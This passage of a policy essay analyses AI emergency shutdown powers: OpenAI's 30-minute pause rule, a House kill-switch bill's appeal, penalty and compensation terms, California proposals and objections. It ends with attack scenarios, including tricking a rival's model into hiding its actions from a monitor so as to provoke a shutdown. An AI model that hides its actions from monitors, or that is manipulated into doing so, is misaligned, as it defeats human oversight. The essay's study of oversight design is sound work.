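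OpenAI's 30-minute rule addresses indecision inside the company by requiring a pause unless responders identify a false alarm within that time. The rule makes a difference when responders can't tell within 30 minutes whether an alert is real. Suppose OpenAI receives 100 alerts, five of them real. In 30 minutes, responders clear 60 of the 95 false alarms and confirm two of the five real dangers. Three of the 38 unresolved alerts are real. OpenAI's rule pauses all 38 agents, while a rule that required proof of danger would pause none of them.

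If each pause does 1 unit of harm and each missed danger does 50, pausing the 38 agents does 38 units of harm and prevents 150. But if each pause did 10 units of harm, because customers relied on the agents, the same policy would do 380. Pausing by default stops being worthwhile at about 4 units per pause. It therefore suits a company's own research agents much better than a model used by hospitals. Officials should have to give a reason before pausing a model that hospitals use.

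A dangerous agent might do a lot of damage in half an hour. Pausing automatically at the alert would save that time, and staff could restart the agent once they had cleared it. In the same example, this would add 60 short pauses for false alarms that the responders would otherwise have cleared. That might be acceptable if each lasts 15 minutes. OpenAI's rule keeps a person in charge but may make responders lazy, because pausing an agent is easier to defend than clearing one that later turns out to be dangerous. The company could discourage this by recording how many pauses proved unnecessary and how hard the responders had tried to resolve the alert.

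### Getting an order lifted

The House bill sets no expiry date for a shutdown order and doesn't require the secretary to lift it once the danger has passed. A company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force meanwhile. If the secretary hasn't answered within five days, the request fails, so a company that used its full 48 hours could wait a week without being given reasons.

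If nobody decides in time, OpenAI's rule starts a pause, whereas this clause continues a shutdown. The sponsors presumably don't want a dangerous model to return because an official missed a deadline. But the secretary has little incentive to answer, since silence has the same effect as a refusal and takes less work. The secretary would also be reconsidering their own order. A law could reverse the default by letting the order lapse after seven days unless the secretary showed an outside judge why it was still necessary. Officials could still act immediately. The judge would need to be able to extend the order, because it could otherwise end before officials understood the danger, as in the earlier calculation of halts that expire each year.

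The company can also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. The bill sets no deadline for the court's decision, but it doesn't stop the court from suspending the order in the meantime. Court review may come too late to help a company whose model has been off for a month, but it can still discourage officials from issuing later orders without good reason. California's advisers would also keep an order in force during a court challenge, but let the developer ask a judge to suspend it temporarily. Unlike the House bill, their plan requires officials to lift the order when the immediate danger is over.

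After each use of the tool in California, the state's Office of Emergency Services would investigate and update its safety guidance. If that office had also advised on the order, an outside investigator would be more independent. Private auditors also find it hard to stay independent. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies, according to a CalMatters story in the Long Beach Post. The state's advisers suggest that officials could assign auditors to companies instead of letting companies choose their own.

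The House bill does more to preserve evidence than to publish it. A company that receives an order must keep the model's weights and operating records, so that investigators could examine the system later and the company could restart it. The secretary must also report to Congress on the incident and the order, but the bill sets no deadline for the report and doesn't require it to estimate the damage the shutdown did. The bill would also exempt companies' confidential information from freedom of information requests. Some secrecy is sensible, because the records might reveal how to attack the system, but outsiders would then find it hard to learn whether a shutdown was justified.

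When one power has strict limits, officials may use another instead. Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers make temporary emergency regulations, which lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them and after 30 days in any case. During the COVID-19 pandemic, ministers relied on other laws. The AI Kill Switch Act has a similar weakness, because it would create a new power while leaving the old ones available. An administration that found the Act's conditions inconvenient could still send a company an export control letter, as happened in June. If Congress wants its limits to work, it should also say when officials may use other laws to shut down a model.

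### Who pays for a mistake?

A company that defied an emergency order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day. The smallest company the bill covers earns $500 million a year from its system, or about $1.4 million a day, so the penalty could be almost 15 times its daily revenue. Few companies would risk that penalty, even to resist an order they thought unlawful. The bill provides no compensation for anyone harmed by a needless shutdown.

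Compensation could make officials more careful without slowing them down. If the agency in the earlier example had to compensate hospitals, shops and banks from its own budget, its threshold for use would rise from 2.5 to 7.5 per cent, which is the right level when all the harm is counted. Paying from the government's general funds would help the hospitals but give the agency no new reason for restraint. However, officials who feared for their budget might become too cautious, particularly if they received no credit for disasters they prevented.

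The swine flu programme shows that compensation can also make a measure easier to use. In the summer of 1976 insurers refused to cover the vaccine makers against injury claims, and the makers wouldn't supply the vaccine without protection. Congress then arranged for injured people to claim against the federal government instead of the makers, which allowed vaccinations to begin. A law that fully repaid AI companies for income lost in a shutdown would reduce their resistance to shutdowns, but it would also give them less reason to prevent the incidents that lead to them. Compensating customers instead, whether or not the alarm was false, would avoid much of that problem.

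### Objections and replies

In October, Frazier and Lisa Klaassen objected in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026) that lawmakers have left it "dangerously unclear" who would use a kill switch, what it would turn off and when using it would be justified. Lieu's office argues almost the opposite, saying that officials had to use an export law "awkwardly" in June and that the bill would give the government clear authority and a process for using it. The bill specifies who gives the order and which companies must obey, but its definition of a covered incident leaves mostly open when an order would be justified.

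Authority could also become unclear if several governments hold it. If Congress and California both create a shutdown power, either could stop a model on its own. With the error rates used above, at least one of two independent officials would order a needless shutdown in 19 per cent of false alarms, compared with 10 per cent for a single official, while both would fail to act in only 1 per cent of real emergencies. Lieu wants federal AI rules to set a minimum that states can exceed. That may work well for safety testing, but for shutdowns it could let the government that is quicker to order one decide for both.

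Paul objected that the open-ended requirement in Kennedy's bill could reach search engines and medical software. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into their systems for analysing prescriptions. The House bill largely avoids this by covering only systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop and whose operators earn at least $500 million a year from them. But it also covers companies that build such a model into their own products, so a very large medical software firm might qualify. The secretary would also have to update these definitions every year, and could extend the power to smaller companies without another vote in Congress.

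Some supporters think shutdown powers would help the industry. "Brakes are the reason cars go fast," says Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, in the sponsors' announcement. He expects developers who can monitor and shut down their agents to release products sooner and enter "higher-stakes markets". He may be right, but people who worry about false reassurance fear that same outcome.

Attackers could also misuse a switch. A criminal who got control of a developer's shutdown system could cut off every hospital that used the developer's model. The House bill would leave the controls with each company, so breaking into the homeland security department would not be enough to turn anything off. But an attacker could still forge an order from the department, and a company facing a penalty of $20 million a day might obey before checking it. Calling the department back on a number agreed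 in advance would take a few minutes and would catch most forged orders.

The trigger is harder to protect than the switch. Someone who wanted to disable a rival's model could trick it into hiding its actions from a monitor and then report the model to the government. Under the House bill, this would be a genuine covered incident even though the attacker had caused it, and technical protections for the switch would not help. A secretary who had to choose the least restrictive sufficient measure could block the attacker's account, but an automatic trigger that shut down the whole model would do what the attacker wanted.
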